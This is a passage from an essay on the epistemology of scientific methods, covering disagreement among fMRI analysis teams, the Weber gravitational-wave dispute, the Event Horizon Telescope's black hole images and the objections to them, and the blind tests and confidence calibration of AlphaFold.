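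No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of them reported an effect, and for three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended heavily on which team had written the paper. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with the half that an even split would have produced.

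The teams' maps were more alike than their verdicts. Before the teams applied any threshold, most of the maps for each hypothesis showed broadly similar patterns. When the organisers applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the verdicts still varied about as much. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced maps showing the opposite pattern to most of the others, and at least four of those teams had made the mistake of not separating the response to a possible gain from the response to the task in general.

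In a betting market, researchers overestimated how many teams would report an effect. Those who had analysed the data expected an average of 60% and outsiders expected 69%, but the true average was under a third.

When the organisers combined all the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses and concluded that fMRI can give reliable answers. The combined result is probably better than a typical team's, but any fault in the scans themselves would have affected all 70 teams, so it doesn't provide the independent check that two unrelated kinds of microscope do when they agree. The study also can't establish which teams were right. To rely on the most competent teams, someone would have to judge competence without already knowing the answer.

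### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists often cannot do this. His main example is Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland who tried to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space-time that follow from Einstein's general theory of relativity. Weber hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into electrical signals. In 1969 he reported about seven peaks a day. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, says this was about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

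Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* quotes the core of Collins's argument. To learn whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look. They can tell a detector is good only if it gives the correct result, and the correct result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. Repeating the experiment does not resolve this, because anyone who dislikes the outcome can say the repetition was badly done. Weber criticised all six of the other experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

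Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they judged one another's work partly by reputation, personality, laboratory size and even nationality. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that this does not follow, since people may use bad criteria when good ones are available. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins says the dispute ended around 1975 because physicists, beginning with Richard Garwin, published forthright rejections of Weber based on "essentially ambivalent results".

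The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks the evidence was much clearer. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They also analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. Most importantly, they calibrated their detectors by putting pulses of known energy into the bars. They could detect these pulses, but Weber's method of analysis could not. Weber also admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors.

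The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* accepts Hacking's argument from coincidence, which holds that different instruments are unlikely to agree by chance. When only one kind of apparatus can be used, the article recommends calibration, which means testing the apparatus on a case where the answer is already known.

Collins replies, in a summary of *Changing Order* (1985), that calibration need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that the artificial pulses resembled gravitational waves. For example, an electrical pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a wave would act on all of it. Weber did argue that real waves must be longer than the pulses, since his method was better at finding them. Collins adds that he never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. Franklin grants in notes to the encyclopedia article that the case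 is not typical, because physicists seldom have reason to doubt that a calibration signal is suitable. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground and describes the dispute as both social and evidential.

Testing on data that contain no effect avoids part of this difficulty, and Weber did this himself. He compared the records of two distant bars, then compared them again with one record shifted in time. A wave would reach both bars almost at once, so any coincidences in the shifted records had to be accidents, and he could subtract them. But Franklin also lists the objection that Weber once reported coincidences between detectors whose data came from times four hours apart. Physicists could see that something was wrong with this result without knowing whether gravitational waves existed, just as Eklund's team could show that a program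 was unreliable without knowing what any part of the brain does.

To accept such a test, people still have to agree that the data contain no effect and that the noise in the data resembles the noise in a real experiment. Slotnick's objection to the resting scans has the same form as Collins's objection to the pulses. But Eklund's team could investigate Slotnick's objection by changing the timetables and removing the signals from the veins, and neither step required an opinion about any disputed brain response. The regress is a real obstacle only when people cannot find such a step, which seems to be rarer than Collins suggests.

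The test can also reveal only false positives, so a detector that never reported anything would pass. People who say there is no signal, as Weber's critics did, have to show that they would have detected one, and for that they need artificial signals like the calibration pulses.

### What researchers changed

AFNI's maintainers reran the tests on the same open data. They then replaced the bell-shaped curve with one that falls off more slowly and added a permutation test. Permutation tests are now available for all three packages.

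Users changed more slowly. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* examined 388 studies, 270 of which tested clusters. About 53% of those 270 used a threshold laxer than 0.001 or did not report one, compared with about 61% in an earlier survey. FSL users mostly kept the default of 0.01. Far fewer studies than before skipped the correction for multiple tests.

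Researchers have kept using the test. For *Precision fMRI and cluster‐failure in the individual brain* (2024), a team scanned nine people at rest in a more powerful scanner, analyzed the scans as if the people had been doing tasks, and counted the false activations that different smoothing methods produced.

Botvinik-Nezer and her colleagues recommended that researchers analyse complex data in several ways and share their full maps so that others can combine them. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) develops statistics for combining the maps and tests them on those of 55 of the 70 teams. It assumes that every analysis is correct. This is convenient for studying how results vary, but we know that some of the 70 teams had set up their models wrongly. Combining the maps therefore does not replace testing each method on data with a known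 answer, which the 2020 study also recommended.

In 2025 another group repeated the many-teams experiment with fNIRS, a related technique that measures blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the skull. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports 38 analyses. In the group data, at least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses, more than agreed on most of the fMRI hypotheses. The teams agreed less where earlier research gave weak or inconsistent support, and they mostly rejected those hypotheses even though the organisers expected them to hold. The strongly supported effects may have been easier to detect, but some teams could also have adjusted their analyses until the results matched earlier studies, which is the worry van Fraassen raised about microscopes.

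## Black hole images computed from sparse data

Scientists can adjust an analysis until it matches a prediction as easily as they can adjust it to match earlier results. The astronomers who made the first picture of a black hole had particular reason to worry about this, because they had no earlier picture to compare theirs with but knew roughly what to expect from general relativity. A black hole gives off no light, but the hot gas around it does, and the black hole's gravity bends that light, so the theory predicts a bright ring around a dark "shadow". In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, which links radio telescopes around the world, published a picture of such a ring around M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87.

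The ring is about 40 microarcseconds across, which is about how big an orange on the Moon would look from Earth. A microarcsecond is a millionth of an arcsecond, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

### From pairs of telescopes to a picture

The finest detail a telescope can show depends on the wavelength divided by the telescope's width. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, a dish would have to be nearly 11,000 kilometres wide to separate details 25 microarcseconds apart. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration instead used seven telescopes at five sites, in Chile, Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico and Spain, and observed the black hole M87* on four nights in April 2017. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) explains how the collaboration turned the recordings into a picture.

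A computer compares the radio waves that two telescopes recorded at the same moment. The result, called a visibility, is one value of the picture's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of striped patterns with different spacings and directions. In symbols,

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at each point of the sky, and u and v are the east–west and north–south distances between the two telescopes, in wavelengths, as seen from the black hole. Each pair of telescopes therefore measures the strength and position of one pattern of stripes at a time. The farther apart the telescopes are, the finer the stripes. The distances change as the Earth turns, so each pair measures a series of patterns during the night.

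If astronomers could measure every pattern, a single standard calculation would give them the picture. Seven telescopes form 21 pairs, but two stand close together in Chile and two in Hawaii, so in effect there are only ten pairs. Most patterns therefore go unmeasured. Adding an unmeasured pattern to a picture does not change how well it fits the data, so very different pictures can fit equally well.

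The measurements also contain errors. The air above each telescope delays the waves by an unknown amount, for example, which shifts the stripes. Astronomers can cancel such errors by adding up the measurements around a triangle of telescopes. Suppose that the three telescopes have errors e1, e2 and e3, and that the true positions of the stripes (their phases) are p12, p23 and p31. Then

(p12 + e1 − e2) + (p23 + e2 − e3) + (p31 + e3 − e1) = p12 + p23 + p31

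This sum, called the closure phase, is free of the individual telescopes' errors. Some information is lost, though, because seven telescopes give 21 phases but only 15 independent closure phases.

Astronomers have to add assumptions to choose among the pictures that fit the data. In the traditional method, CLEAN, they treat the picture as a collection of points of light. Because the data have gaps, even a single point appears as a bright spot surrounded by fainter false ones, called sidelobes. CLEAN finds the brightest spot, subtracts the whole pattern that a point there would produce, and repeats. The user can restrict the search to a small area, called a box.

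In a newer approach, regularised maximum likelihood, the software starts from a trial picture and changes it step by step to make a score as small as possible:

J = Σ αχ² − Σ βS

Each χ² measures how badly the picture fits one kind of data. Each S measures how strongly the picture has a property astronomers consider plausible, such as smoothness. People choose the weights α and β. If they make β too large, the picture looks plausible but does not fit the data.

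Users of both methods often alternate them with self-calibration, in which the software treats the current picture as correct, calculates the telescope errors that would explain its mismatch with the data, and corrects the data for them. This helps when the picture is nearly right, but when it is wrong, self-calibration can change the data to agree with the mistake.

### How the collaboration tested the ring

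The collaboration first split its imaging work among four teams and barred them from discussing their images, or even the quality of the data, with one another. Two teams mainly used CLEAN and two used the newer approach. When the teams compared their images after seven weeks, all four showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and brightness varied a good deal between teams.

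In the second stage the collaboration tried to depend less on anyone's judgement. It invented four sources: a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs. All four would produce visibilities broadly like those from M87*, although two are not ring-shaped. The astronomers calculated what the telescopes would have recorded from each source, adding a jet, noise and realistic telescope errors. They then ran three imaging programs, with thousands of combinations of settings, on both the simulated and the real data.

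The astronomers kept a combination of settings only if its picture of M87* fit the real data from all four nights and its pictures of the invented sources were close enough to the originals. The comparison with invented sources is a known-answer test, but the astronomers used it to choose the settings as well as to check them.

| Program | Method | Combinations tried | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
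| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 |
| eht-imaging | Regularised maximum likelihood | 37,500 | 1,572 |
| SMILI | Regularised maximum likelihood | 10,800 | 529 |

Settings chosen in this way might favour the shapes used to choose them. To check, the collaboration left out each invented source in turn, chose settings with the other three, and tried to reconstruct the missing one. When it left out the disc, all three programs still produced a disc, even though two of the three remaining sources were a ring and a crescent. Settings that turned everything into a ring would probably have failed this test. The test was weaker for the ring, because a crescent of the same diameter remained among the sources used to choose the settings.

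Using the best settings, each of the three programs produced one picture of M87* for each of the four nights. All twelve pictures show a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that is brighter on its southern side. They also show bright knots along the ring, but these changed with the method and the settings, and the collaboration warned readers to interpret them with caution.

The astronomers also left out the data from one site at a time. The ring still appeared without the Hawaiian telescopes. It also appeared without the Mexican telescope, but its bright part moved to the opposite side. The program could not reconstruct the ring properly when the data from Chile or Spain was missing. The astronomers also understood the Mexican telescope's errors least, so the evidence for the ring seems stronger than the evidence for its bright southern side.

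Between observations of M87*, the telescopes recorded a bright galaxy core called 3C 279. The same three programs showed it as two bright patches about 100 microarcseconds apart, with no ring. The astronomers also inferred broadly similar telescope errors from the two objects, including some large ones in Mexico. This suggests the errors were real, because errors that the software produced only by fitting a ring to M87* would be unlikely to match those from 3C 279.

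The collaboration's final measurement of the ring's diameter was 42 ± 3 microarcseconds, as quoted by Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*. They argue that there is no ring.

### A different picture from the same data

Makoto Miyoshi and two colleagues made their own picture from the collaboration's public data. It shows a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds from the core, a less certain feature to the west, and faint emission along a jet. They were suspicious of the collaboration's picture partly because it did not show M87's jet, which astronomers had photographed many times at longer wavelengths.

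Miyoshi and colleagues also pointed to the size of the ring. The telescopes had made few measurements of stripes about 42 microarcseconds apart, and none of stripes 44 to 46 microarcseconds apart. Because of this gap, a single point of light produces false bright spots, called sidelobes, about 45 microarcseconds away that are more than 70% as bright as the point itself. Miyoshi and colleagues think the collaboration mistook this pattern for a ring because it searched for light only in a very small area.

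Their best evidence comes from changing the size of the box. They corrected the data using the collaboration's ring and then ran CLEAN with larger and larger boxes. The ring was recognisable in boxes up to 120 microarcseconds wide but had disappeared at 240. When they ran the collaboration's own DIFMAP program without its box of about 60 microarcseconds, they got a core and a knot instead of a ring.

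This shows that the ring, at least in CLEAN, depends on assuming that the source is compact. The collaboration had reason to assume this, because bright patches outside the small area would make the visibilities vary during the night in ways that no compact picture could fit, and it rejected pictures that fitted badly. But DIFMAP's pictures passed that test only after the collaboration allowed for an extra 10% error in the data, while the other two programs' pictures passed without it. Miyoshi and colleagues examined only DIFMAP, the program whose pictures fitted the data least well. They call the other two new and difficult to study, and reasoned that one program was enough because all three had given essentially the same picture.

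Miyoshi and colleagues also tried to produce a ring where there was none. They simulated noiseless data from a single point of light, self-calibrated it against the collaboration's ring, and ran CLEAN in a small box, which produced a ring. When they calibrated the same data against two points, they got two points. This shows that self-calibration can impose a false picture when there are few telescopes, but not that the collaboration made this mistake. DIFMAP begins by calibrating against a single point and the other programs begin with a round blur, so none of them starts from a ring. Miyoshi and colleagues also started with a point, so self-calibration could have imposed the bright core in their own image.

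A third set of tests fits their argument less well than they acknowledge. They gave DIFMAP simulated data from a core and a knot, and it lost the knot in 11 of 12 cases, so they concluded that the program could not be trusted. But it returned a point when they gave it data from a single point, and also when they gave it pure noise. If the gaps and the small box were enough to create a ring, we would expect to see one in these tests. Losing a faint knot is a real fault, but it is different from creating a false ring. The tests are not conclusive, because the simulated data included at most ordinary random noise, not the large telescope errors in the real data.

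The two pictures fit the closure phases about equally well. The typical mismatch was 40.5 degrees for the core and knot and 38.5 for the ring on the first two nights, and 43.2 and 43.7 on the last two. The core-and-knot picture fits the strengths of the visibilities better, but Miyoshi and colleagues had already used each picture to correct the data they compared it with. They grant that such a comparison tests only whether a picture is consistent with itself. Their core-and-knot picture also consists of thousands of separate points, so it has enough freedom to fit the data well without being correct, and it includes a bright spot at one edge that they say is not real.

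They make a good point that keeping the four teams apart stopped them from copying one another but could not remove an expectation they all shared. Everyone knew that a black hole of six billion solar masses at M87's distance should have a shadow about 40 microarcseconds wide. But the expectation was vague. Estimates from the motions of stars and from the motions of gas gave different masses for the black hole, so the collaboration gave a predicted range of 19 to 38 microarcseconds.

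The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration replied on its website, in *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, that the dissenters had misunderstood the data and the methods. It says that a ring appears under a broad range of assumptions, including different fields of view. It also says that the data cannot show what the large-scale jet looks like, which is consistent with its earlier tests, where none of the programs recovered a jet added to the simulated sources. Miyoshi and colleagues object that the simulated jet was smooth, and that a lumpy one might have distorted the image of the centre.

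### Other analysts and other nights

The reply also lists four reanalyses by independent groups (Arras and colleagues, Carilli and Thyagarajan, Lockhart and Gralla, and Patel and colleagues), all of which found a ring. *Hybrid Mapping of the Black Hole Shadow in M87*, one of the four, uses hybrid mapping, which alternates between CLEAN and self-calibration. Miyoshi and colleagues used the same technique, so technique alone does not explain why they found no ring.

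These groups did not share the collaboration's habits and were partly independent of its software, but they all analysed the 2017 data, with the same gaps. Hacking's argument from coincidence is therefore little help, because the dissenters proposed those gaps as the shared cause of error.

New observations can test whether gaps in the data created the ring. In 2024 the collaboration published a picture of M87* based on 2018 data, which it says confirmed the first picture, from 2017 data. A single point of light would have produced a different pattern in 2018 than in 2017, so a ring created by the 2017 pattern should have changed or disappeared. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) notes that another picture, based on 2021 data, appeared in 2025.

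The new pictures and the reanalyses can each catch errors that the other might miss. The collaboration made its 2018 picture with much the same tools as the first, so a fault in those tools could have affected both. The outside groups used a variety of techniques, but on the old data. If the ring is false, one error must have produced it again in the new data, and the same error or another must have produced it again when outside groups analyzed the old data. That is possible, but much less likely than an error in the original picture alone.

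The case for a ring around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, is less secure. The collaboration published a picture of it in 2022, also from 2017 data. Sagittarius A* can change within tens of minutes, but the telescopes needed about 12 hours of observations, so the astronomers had to combine measurements of a changing object. They used four programs and published a large collection of pictures that fitted the data. Only 2% had no ring, but this is not the probability that there is no ring, because the figure also depends on which programs and settings people tried. The collaboration had given a similar warning about its collections of M87* pictures.

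In 2024 Miyoshi and colleagues also reanalysed these data and published a different picture, dominated by a point-like source. According to the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A**, their criticisms included claims that the Collaboration had ignored the false pattern around each point of light and had preferred shapes that appeared often over pictures that fitted the data. The Collaboration replies that CLEAN explicitly removes the pattern and that it considered only pictures that already fitted the data.

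The response's most serious complaint is that the dissenters made no allowance for the changes in Sagittarius A* during the night. It also says that they self-calibrated their data against a point without testing whether this favoured point-like pictures. According to the response, the dissenters again showed that their procedure would produce a false ring if they first calibrated the data against a ring. The collaboration regards this as evidence against the dissenters' procedure, not its own, but admits that it has not completely ruled out other shapes. A second picture from another year did the most to answer the doubts about M87*, and no such picture of Sagittarius A* exists yet.

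### Reliability as a reason for belief

The collaboration's defence rests largely on how its programs performed in tests, and hardly at all on anyone having followed their calculations. Durán and Formanek defend this kind of justification under the name computational reliabilism. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine, which can be expected to make another good cup tomorrow, while a bad machine makes one only by luck.

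On Goldman's original view, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody needs to show that it is. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for science. They say researchers must also have reasons to think a program is reliable, and that the methods supplying those reasons must themselves be reliable. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

They name four sources of such reasons. Verification and validation are among the strongest. Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether its results match the world. The collaboration ran tests of this kind, although they compared the programs' results with simulated objects rather than real ones.

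Another source is robustness, the agreement of several different models. Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who says the models must differ in structure, not just in their settings. By that standard, agreement among the 37,500 versions of eht-imaging counts for less than agreement between eht-imaging and DIFMAP, which work quite differently.

A third source is the track record of similar techniques. Astronomers have used CLEAN for decades and know its weaknesses. The newer programs have a shorter record, as Miyoshi and colleagues complained, but it now includes several objects whose images were not rings.

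The last source is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. The collaboration seems to have agreed, since it designed its second stage to reduce the role of experts. Both sides in the dispute have plenty of experience with radio telescopes, so expertise could not have settled it.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that nobody can establish that a program is reliable, meaning that its results are mostly true, without some idea of how often they are false. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

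When the collaboration left out each invented source in turn, none of its three programs turned the disc or the pair of blobs into a ring, so they passed all six tests for false rings. Even if these had been six independent trials on randomly chosen objects, a program that produced false rings 39% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of passing them all, since 0.61^6 is about 0.05. But the trials were neither independent nor random, because people invented the objects and nobody knows what range of shapes the centres of galaxies have.

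The objection is therefore right that nobody knows the overall error rate. It is weaker against the narrower claim that gaps in the 2017 data did not create the ring, because astronomers could test that claim without knowing how often their programs fail in general. They needed a test that would come out differently if the gaps were responsible, and the 2018 data provided one. Such checks can rule out particular errors one at a time, but not an error that nobody has thought of.

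### Where opacity does harm

Astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse it. The picture from the 2018 observations took about six years to appear, and more telescopes would add to the backlog. Neural networks could speed up the work, but they are even harder to follow than the programs astronomers already use. The philosophers Doboszewski and Elder ask whether this epistemic opacity, meaning that nobody can inspect all the steps that matter, is a good reason not to use them.

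Doboszewski and Elder see little need for a program to be explainable if certain conditions hold. Its trainers should use examples that cover a wide range of possibilities, and keep track of any bias that their choices introduce. They should test it on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. If they use it on something new, its results should also agree with those of independent methods.

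One of their examples comes from the Hubble Space Telescope archive. More than 11,000 volunteers looked through its images and found 1,488 trails left by passing asteroids. Astronomers used these to train a neural network, which then found 2,487 possible new trails. The astronomers examined them and confirmed 1,701. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, because people could judge each picture for themselves. Their judgement was also essential, since nearly a third of the possible trails could not be confirmed.

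A failure in cosmology shows why networks need varied training examples. One network learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe from a single simulated galaxy, with an error of about 10%. It failed when researchers tried it on galaxies from a different set of simulations than the one used to train it, and because it was opaque, they could not easily find out what it had learned.

These conditions are sensible, but they limit what an opaque program can contribute. It mainly saves time on familiar objects, and astronomers can rely on it for new ones only as far as something else confirms its results. For example, some astronomers have used a program called PRIMO to make a picture of M87* twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated black hole images which fine features tend to accompany which coarse ones, and it uses this to fill in detail that the telescopes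 could not measure. Doboszewski and Elder say that nobody should rely on the extra detail, because no independent method can yet check it. They add that even PRIMO's agreement with the earlier picture is weaker evidence than it seems, because PRIMO used the same 2017 data and its simulations assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the earlier picture.

The opacity that worries astronomers most is in the simulations they use to interpret the pictures, not in neural networks. These simulations model how hot, magnetised gas (plasma) moves around a black hole, and astronomers compare them with the pictures. The collaboration did not use them to make the pictures. For M87*, a clear group of simulations matches the observations. For Sagittarius A*, the collaboration tested its simulations against eleven observed properties, and none of the standard ones matched them all. Two matched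 everything except the two properties that describe how the source varies over time. Six experimental simulations seemed at first to match all eleven, but when astronomers ran them for longer, each failed at least one test.

The astronomers do not know why. The simulations may leave out some of the physics, one of the observations may be wrong, or the numerical methods may predict one of the properties badly. Part of this difficulty is old, because people can never tell from a failed prediction alone which assumption was wrong. But in a simulation this complicated, they also cannot trace how a single assumption affects the outcome, so they don't know what to change.

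This is why the same kind of opacity can be harmful in one case but not in another. People can use an opaque program's results without knowing how it works as long as it passes its tests, but if it fails, they have to understand it to find the cause. Any program that learns from the faulty simulations will inherit their faults. PRIMO learned from simulations of this type, so Doboszewski and Elder would trust it less with Sagittarius A* than with M87*.

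## AlphaFold's protein structures and blind tests of a neural network

Biologists can measure the shapes of many proteins, so they can check predictions directly, as nobody can with a picture of the black hole M87*. They can keep a new measurement secret, have a neural network predict the shape, and then see how far off the prediction was. DeepMind's network AlphaFold did much better than its rivals in a test of this kind in 2020.

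A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can quickly read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene, but measuring its shape can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported that about 100,000 proteins had a measured shape, out of billions whose amino acid order was known.

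### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold takes in the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position. It can also use the measured structures of a few relatives, if any exist. The related sequences contain clues about the shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to vary together. A mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens, and gives each amino acid in the chain, or residue, a score that estimates how accurate the prediction is at that point.

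In the first stage, 48 blocks update two tables, one about the aligned sequences and one about every pair of residues. Some of the updates work on three residues at a time, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. The second stage converts the tables into positions. It starts with all the residues at a single point, then moves and rotates each one as if it were not attached to its neighbours. The network then runs again on its own output.

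DeepMind's engineers designed this layout, but the millions of numbers that determine what each block does came from training. The network predicted structures that were already in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, and the training program adjusted the numbers to reduce the errors. For the final version, three-quarters of the training examples were high-confidence predictions that an earlier version had made for other sequences.

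A chemist deriving a protein's shape would start from the forces between atoms and justify each step by physics. AlphaFold's calculation does not include this reasoning. Nobody gave it a formula for scoring hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a protein together, yet the structures it predicts have these bonds in the right places. In Creel's terms, people can read AlphaFold's code but cannot state the algorithm it learned.

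Jumper and colleagues looked inside the network by training an extra output stage for each of its 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures for each protein over four passes. For one protein, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For another, from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly its whole depth. The intermediate structures show when the answer appeared, but not why. They also don't show how a real protein folds, because the network often breaks the chain as it works, while a real chain stays in one piece.

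### Sealed answers

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories that have measured a structure tell the organisers about it before making it public. The organisers release only the sequence, research groups submit their predicted structures, and independent assessors score the predictions blind.

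This is a known-answer test in which the entrants do not have the answer, so they cannot adjust their programs to match it. Keeping the answer secret also exposes a network that has only memorised its training examples.

In the 2020 contest, the second version of AlphaFold placed the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. These figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. Jumper and colleagues say this makes the measure less sensitive to flaws in the experiments but sometimes hides real mistakes.

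DeepMind also tested AlphaFold on structures that entered the archive after the cut-off date for its training data. The median error was 1.46 Å for 3,144 protein chains that did not closely resemble anything in the training data. This test was less strict than CASP, because DeepMind's staff could have looked up the structures, but it covered far more proteins.

The contest has since moved on to harder problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that AlphaFold had largely solved the problem of single proteins by 2020, and that 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions in 2024. Complexes, in which several molecules fit together, remain difficult. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Most groups used a version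 of AlphaFold, and the best ones improved on it partly by generating huge numbers of candidate structures. The groups with the best candidates had a much smaller lead when the assessors looked only at the structure each group had ranked first.

The organisers of CASP described the 2024 results as a "performance plateau" in some key areas. The next contest ended with a meeting in Rome in late 2026. The journalists Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a Chinese team came first in several categories, including single proteins, with a system that runs several prediction programs and selects among their predictions. By then DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

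General-purpose AI agents can now attempt to predict protein structures too. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that agents that write their own code do this reasonably well if they can search databases of sequences and structures, and much less well if they cannot. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts, so their predictions are of little use to a biologist without another way to tell which ones are good.

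### What the confidence score promises

AlphaFold's score for each residue estimates how well the prediction would do on the local distance difference test. An assessor takes the distances from a residue to its neighbours in the measured structure and finds what percentage of them the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The test score is the average of the four percentages. If a prediction gets 60% of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 80% to within 1 Å, 90% to within 2 Å and all of them to within 4 Å, it scores 82.5. A new protein has no measured structure to compare with, so a small part of the network estimates the score. It was trained to do this on proteins whose measured structures were available.

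A confidence score is calibrated if it matches what happens on average. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Jumper and colleagues checked AlphaFold's scores against 10,795 measured chains and fitted a straight line to the results:

true score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

A chain with a predicted score of 90 therefore had a true score of about 88.6 on average, which is very good calibration. But individual chains were scattered around the line, with a correlation of 0.76, so the predicted score accounted for about 58% of the variation in the true score (0.76² ≈ 0.58).

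Biologists usually want a slightly different measure, such as how far an atom is from its true position. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) laid predictions over measured crystal structures and grouped the residues by confidence. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystals.

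| Confidence score | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The errors grow steadily as confidence falls, so the score is informative. Read as a percentage, however, it overstates the chance that a residue is within 2 Å of its true position. In the groups containing scores of 95, 85 and 75, the proportions of residues that close were 90%, 78% and 67%. The score was trained to predict the distances between neighbouring residues, and it can be well calibrated for those without being calibrated for a residue's position in the whole structure. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, for instance, AlphaFold may get each part right and the angle between them wrong.

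People can correct such a mismatch afterwards if they have enough measured structures. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) did this for the surfaces where molecules meet in a complex, in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. Their method, isotonic calibration, finds how often predictions with a given score were good enough, and requires only that this probability never falls as the score rises. If 120 of 200 predictions scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 were good enough, a new prediction in that range would have a 60% chance of being good enough, as long as it resembled the 200.

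CASP's organisers think a structure has very limited value without a reliable estimate of its accuracy. They say the estimates that groups supply with their own models have been consistently reliable, and in 2026 they extended this self-assessment to proteins with small molecules attached.

### Confident predictions against X-ray data

Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and calculate a map of where its electrons are. They then build a model of the atoms to fit the map, and put this model in the archive. Some people had therefore suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it disagreed with the archive.

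Terwilliger and colleagues tested this by calculating new maps from the X-ray data for 102 structures, without using the archived models. An X-ray experiment records the strength of the diffracted beams but not their phases, so a crystallographer needs a starting guess at the structure. The team used AlphaFold's predictions as that guess, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the archived models fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. Bending the predictions to remove large-scale distortions raised their average correlation to only 0.67.

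Each residue also has a side chain, a group of atoms that sticks out from the backbone and often does the protein's chemical work. AlphaFold arranged 20% of the side chains differently from the archived model among residues with a score of at least 70, and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals of the same protein, these figures were 6% and 2%, so the protein's natural flexibility explains only part of the disagreement. The team also checked 733 residues that the original publications had discussed by name. AlphaFold was clearly wrong about 53 of them, also 7%, so it did no better on the residues biologists cared about most.

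Some of the disagreements may not be errors. In one protein, the map was faint where the prediction differed from it, which suggests that the chain takes several shapes there and that AlphaFold may have predicted a less common one. The team counted a side chain as clearly wrong only when the data made the prediction very unlikely, so they think the true error rate is between 7% and 20%.

Terwilliger and colleagues call their findings generally consistent with DeepMind's own earlier estimate that 7% of side chains would be substantially wrong at scores above 90, and 30% at scores between 70 and 90. The findings are therefore not evidence that the confidence score is badly calibrated. Treating a very confident prediction as certain causes problems, because the score does not show which of the confident residues are wrong. Most errors are small but a few are very large, so someone whose work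 depends on one residue cannot rely on the typical error being small.

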